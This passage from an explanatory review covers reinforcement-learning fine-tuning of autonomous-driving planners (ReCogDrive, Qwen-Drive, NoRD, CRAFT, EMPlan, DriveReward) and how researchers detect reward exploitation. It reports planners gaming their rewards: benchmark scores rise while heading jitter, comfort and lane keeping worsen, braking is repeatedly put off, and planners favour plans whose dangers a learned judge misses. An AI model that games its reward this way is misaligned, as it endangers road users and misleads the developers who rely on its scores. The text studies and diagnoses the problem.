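Zhu and colleagues then compared published planners before and after fine-tuning to see whether it had led the planners to exploit these gaps. Scores in the table are out of 100. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned path changes direction, in radians.

| Planner | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
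| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

In the first three rows, the score rose while direction, lane keeping and smoothness got worse. Qwen-Drive changed less, perhaps because it was also rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. NoRD improved on every measure. Zhu and colleagues note that it started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement. It also chooses from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, so it can't produce a wobbling one.

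Fu and colleagues found a much larger loss in extended comfort. It fell from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 in the ReCogDrive family and from 63.7 to 19.7 in Qwen-Drive, so each new plan was often inconsistent with the last. The extended score fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points, although the PDM score rose. Extended comfort makes up an eighth of the weighted average, so a 60-point drop lowers that average by about 7.5 points, enough to explain the whole decline.

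Zhu and colleagues report that the extended score rose by about two points for both ReCogDrive models. They rescored single plans, which apparently left out the comparison between consecutive plans. The official two-stage test includes that comparison, and on it neither ReCogDrive nor Qwen-Drive changed measurably overall. Whether fine-tuning improved the extended score therefore depends on which form of the score researchers use.

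### Gains that depend on the controller

A planner on the road makes a new plan several times a second, so Zhu and colleagues also tested replanning every half second. They used 288 scenes from a set chosen because an earlier planner had failed on it. In one condition the usual controller followed each plan, and in the other the car moved exactly as planned. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the PDM score.

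| Planner | With the controller | Exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |

Fine-tuning improved three of the four planners when they ran with the controller and made them worse when they ran without it. With the controller, fine-tuning reduced the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but without the controller the number rose from 26 to 111.

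The speed plans suggest that the problem was that the car kept putting off braking. In an earlier run of the test without the controller, 83% of the fine-tuned Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down. But the next plan, made half a second later, set a higher speed for the same moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. In 196 scenes every new plan raised the speed in this way, compared with one scene before fine-tuning. A reward for four-second plans would encourage this, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They did rule out a fault in the first plan alone, because removing the controller changed the score by only half a point when they made the car keep its first plan for the whole test.

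Real cars have controllers, so the first column is closer to what would happen on a road. The second column allows motion that no car could perform. But the reversal means that some of these planners drive well only when a particular controller corrects their output, so a developer who uses a different controller can't assume that the gain will carry over.

### Holding on to the pretrained model

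The most common safeguard is a penalty for deviating from the pretrained model, but it can fail. When Fu and colleagues trained ReCogDrive with GRPO, they included an imitation term with a weight of 0.1, as in the original code, and extended comfort still collapsed. NoRD's fixed list of human paths is a stricter safeguard because the planner cannot leave the list, whatever the reward. The list limits the shape of each plan, but the model can still choose any plan on it.

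Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, try to correct the reward signal as well. GRPO compares plans that the car mostly never carries out, so their scores come from simulated futures. These scores are plentiful but biased, since the simulated traffic doesn't behave like the traffic in the actual test. The consequences of driving for real in the simulator are accurate, but informative events such as collisions are rare. CRAFT therefore writes the true advantage of a plan as

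true advantage = Φ + Δ,

where Φ is GRPO's group advantage and Δ is its error. It learns from Φ in every situation the car visits, and estimates Δ from the collisions and rule violations that follow when the car carries out a plan. If the group calculation gives a plan +1 and the plan leads to a crash that makes its true advantage −1.5, the correction is −2.5.

This makes learning easier only if Φ is a reasonable guide. The variance of the correction is

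Var(Δ) = Var(A) + Var(Φ) − 2 Cov(A, Φ),

where A is the true advantage. If A and Φ both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the correction has a variance of 0.4, so it is less noisy than the full advantage. At a correlation of 0.4 the variance is 1.2, and the designer would do better to learn from real outcomes alone.

CRAFT also has an anchor, which starts as the pretrained model and slowly follows the policy. CRAFT penalises the KL divergence between the two in both directions, with more weight on KL(policy ‖ anchor). Because the anchor moves, it slows the policy's departure from human driving but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually go.

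Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three planners and tested them on Bench2Drive. The table gives their driving scores.

| Planner | Pretrained | GRPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.5 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| MindDrive | 62.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 71.1 |

With more training data, CRAFT kept improving while GRPO eventually got worse. Chen and colleagues think bias in the simulated futures had become the main obstacle, which would make this a case of optimising a proxy for too long. The separate tests on SparseDriveV2 support the correction, which added 2.7 points, but they don't show what the anchor contributes, because no version has the other two parts without it. CRAFT also lowered the success rate at merging from 46% to 40% for HiP-AD and from 44% to 40% for SparseDriveV2, a drop that the averages don't show, although it raised the rate for MindDrive.

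The correction covers only collisions and rule violations. If a car wobbles or brakes late without causing either, the model has nothing to learn from, so the faults that Zhu and colleagues found could remain.

### Learning from takeovers

Another approach is to collect training data where the model fails. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an expert watches the model drive in CARLA and takes over for 2.5 seconds when it fails to slow for a car ahead, is about to crash or gets stuck in traffic. The model learns to imitate the expert's corrections. It also writes short descriptions of what it is doing, and Gao and colleagues label the last second before each takeover with a warning so that the model learns to react earlier.

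In the last training stage, GRPO, the model proposes eight responses to a reconstructed takeover scene. Each response loses reward for its distance from the expert's path and another 30 points for every step in collision. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the model close to the version trained on the corrections.

Over three rounds, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the average time to collision rose from 7.2 to 8.1 seconds. Most of the gain came from the takeover data. In the first round, GRPO contributed 0.5 points of the 3.0-point rise in the score.

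The first-round tests also show how much the choice of reward matters. The table gives the results before GRPO and after GRPO with different rewards.

| Reward in the last stage | Driving score | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 87.25 | 7.99 s |
| Distance from the expert's path | 87.22 | 7.54 s |
| Collisions | 87.28 | 7.88 s |
| Both | 87.79 | 8.16 s |

Training on distance alone left the driving score unchanged but removed most of the safety margin that the earlier steps had added. The differences in driving score are small, and the table gives no margins of error, but time to collision fell by as much as the warnings had raised it.

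The expert here is a rule-based planner with full information about the simulated world. Learning from its corrections makes the car safer by the planner's standards, but this is little evidence of whether the car drives like a human.

### The same method for simulated traffic

*RIFT* (2025) applies the group comparison to the cars around the one under test. It starts from a model pretrained on nuPlan and fine-tunes it in CARLA, where each background vehicle proposes a group of trajectories and learns from their relative rewards. The aim is realistic traffic that a user can control.

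A planner that learns to exploit its reward becomes a worse driver, which a good test can reveal. But background traffic is part of the test. If background cars learn to avoid collisions by giving way to everyone, as the Tartu cars on the main road often did, a reckless planner will look safe. Fine-tuned traffic therefore needs to be checked against human driving even when its own collision rate is very low.

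### Preferences between plans

A designer who can't define good driving may still be able to choose the better of two drives. A reward model can learn from such choices. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers drive A to drive B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the model fits their choices by giving A a reward ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than B's. The comparisons determine rewards only for the kinds of drives that people compared. For other drives the model has to extrapolate, and a policy trained to maximize reward will tend to find drives to which the model gives too high a reward.

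Human comparisons are expensive, so designers sometimes assume instead that the recorded drive is better than anything else the model proposes for the same scene. These implicit preferences need no raters, but they have the same fault as distance-based rewards. At the 60/40 junction, yielding would count as the worse choice in every scene where the recorded driver went.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use rules to choose between plans that are already human-like. Their planner, EMPlan, scores 256 candidate paths. For preference training it keeps the quarter closest to the human path and gives each one the reward

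R = 0.1 ln(human-likeness) + 0.5 ln NC + 0.5 ln DAC + ln[(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12].

Plans scoring above −0.6 count as desirable and those scoring below −1.0 as undesirable. Training makes desirable plans more probable, and undesirable plans less probable, than they were under the pretrained model. This doesn't require matched pairs, so every clearly good or bad plan can be used.

The logarithms stop progress from making up for a collision, because ln 0 is minus infinity. Human-likeness has little influence, since halving it lowers the total by only 0.07, about as much as a 7% drop in the weighted average in the last term. The threshold for a desirable plan is lenient. A plan with full progress and comfort that gets too close to another car has a last term of ln(7/12), or −0.54, so it can still count as desirable if it follows the human path closely enough.

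EMPlan's PDM score rose from 88.3 to 89.6. The same kind of score produced the labels and measured the result, and the test traffic did not react, so this gain can't show whether the planner exploited the rules. Chen and colleagues also trained every fine-tuned version with both preferences and a direct reward signal, so it is impossible to tell how much the preferences contributed. They leave tests with reactive traffic to future work.

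### Vision-language models as judges

Rule-based scores need a detailed map and the exact position of every road user. A vision-language model could evaluate a plan from camera images alone, and might recognise a red light or a solid line that the rules leave out.

*CLIP*, a model that measures how well images and text match, can supply a reward by comparing the camera image with written descriptions. The reward is high when the image resembles a description of safe driving and low when it resembles a description of danger. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines this comparison with the car's motion and with a larger, slower model that describes the scene. Including motion matters because an image shows little about whether the car is making progress, so a car parked on an empty road would look safe at every step.

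*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a dedicated judge model with a billion parameters. The model receives the front camera view, the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and the proposed path as a list of positions. It writes out its reasoning, then scores the path on the five parts of the PDM score, whether it follows the command, and whether it obeys the law.

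The judge's training labels come from rules and a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5, not from people. The rules produce the PDM terms and the command score, and Qwen3.5 labels whether a plan runs a red light or crosses a solid line. On 5,000 test samples, the judge matched these labels 81% of the time on collisions, 81% on staying on the road and 98% on legality. Illegal plans are rare in the data, so a judge that labelled every plan legal would also score well on legality. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements.

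An error rate of 19% on collisions is high for a training signal. If errors are independent, the judge scores all four plans in a GRPO group correctly only 42% of the time. Training on the judge's scores still raised the true PDM score of a planner with 8 billion parameters from 85.6 to 86.8, compared with 87.9 when it trained on the true score directly. The policy had therefore not simply learned to raise the judge's score, at least by the end of this training. Plotting both scores over time would test this more clearly by showing whether they diverge, but Chen and colleagues do not report the judge's score during training.

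Another of their tests does show how a policy could exploit the judge. They had a planner propose four plans for each scene and selected the one the judge rated highest. The overall score rose from 90.3 to 90.5, whereas always choosing the best plan would have given 93.0. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision all fell. Selecting by rating favours plans whose dangers the judge fails to detect, and reinforcement learning makes a similar selection many thousands of times.

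In closed loop on Bench2Drive, better driving scores came with a rougher ride.

| Reward in training | Driving score | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| PDM score estimated by the judge | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| True PDM score | 55.0 | 14.8 |
| True PDM score plus the judge's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 11.4 |

Fine-tuning on the true PDM score made the ride even rougher, so the judge is not the main cause. Some discomfort may be unavoidable on this benchmark, which includes many sudden hazards. The rule-based expert used in the takeover study scores 96 for driving but only 22 for comfort. However, the best fine-tuned planner has half the expert's comfort score and a far lower driving score.

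### How researchers catch exploitation

Researchers found the faults above by measuring something that the reward left out. Continuous measures are more useful for this than pass rates. Zhu and colleagues tested a nuPlan planner called Plan-R1. After fine-tuning, its closed-loop score in replayed traffic rose by 3.4 points and its peak jerk rose by 0.14 m/s³, but its comfort pass rate showed no clear change.

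Designers tend to add useful test measures to the reward, and Fu and colleagues suggest doing so with extended comfort. Adding a measure can improve the behaviour it tracks. Zhu and colleagues examined a method that searches for the plan with the highest predicted score. Under the original PDM score, its top-rated plans drove in the wrong direction more often as the search continued. Under a score that includes direction, compliance with the correct direction improved slightly. But once a measure becomes a training target, it no longer provides independent evidence, so the designer needs a new one for testing.

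Breaking a score into parts can also show where a gain came from. A plan that crashes gets no credit for progress, so average progress can rise just because fewer plans crash. After fine-tuning, the share of NoRD's plans that passed the collision and road checks rose by about 11 percentage points. Its reported progress also rose, although the plans were slower and shorter. Here the gain in progress came from fewer failed plans, which is reassuring, but a planner that drove faster and crashed as often as before could get the same increase.

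Fu and colleagues tested in two ways whether planners use their cameras sensibly. They first replaced every image with plain grey, which would barely affect a planner that had learned to ignore its cameras. This lowered all seven planners' scores more after fine-tuning than before, so fine-tuning had not taught them to ignore the cameras. The second test used blurred images, and a planner that had learned to cope with blur lost some of that ability during GRPO. It still made progress on blurred images, but it kept smaller safety margins and caused more collisions.

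Plan-R1's score also rose in reactive traffic, by 6.7 points, which was more than in replayed traffic. But nuPlan's reactive cars are rule-based, so this doesn't show that the planner can handle human drivers. For planners that drive from camera images, changing the controller was at least as informative as changing the traffic.

People could judge what no formula covers, but in this work their ratings are used more often as a reward than as a test. On a second dataset, NoRD was trained on a score based on paths that human raters had graded. A plan earns a rated path's grade if it is close enough to that path after three and five seconds, with a larger margin at higher speeds. What the car does between those moments doesn't affect the score, so a policy could swerve or brake hard without being penalised. Catching that would take raters who watch the whole drive and whose ratings aren't used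 for training. The studies of CRAFT, EMPlan, DriveReward and takeover data all rely on automatic scores.
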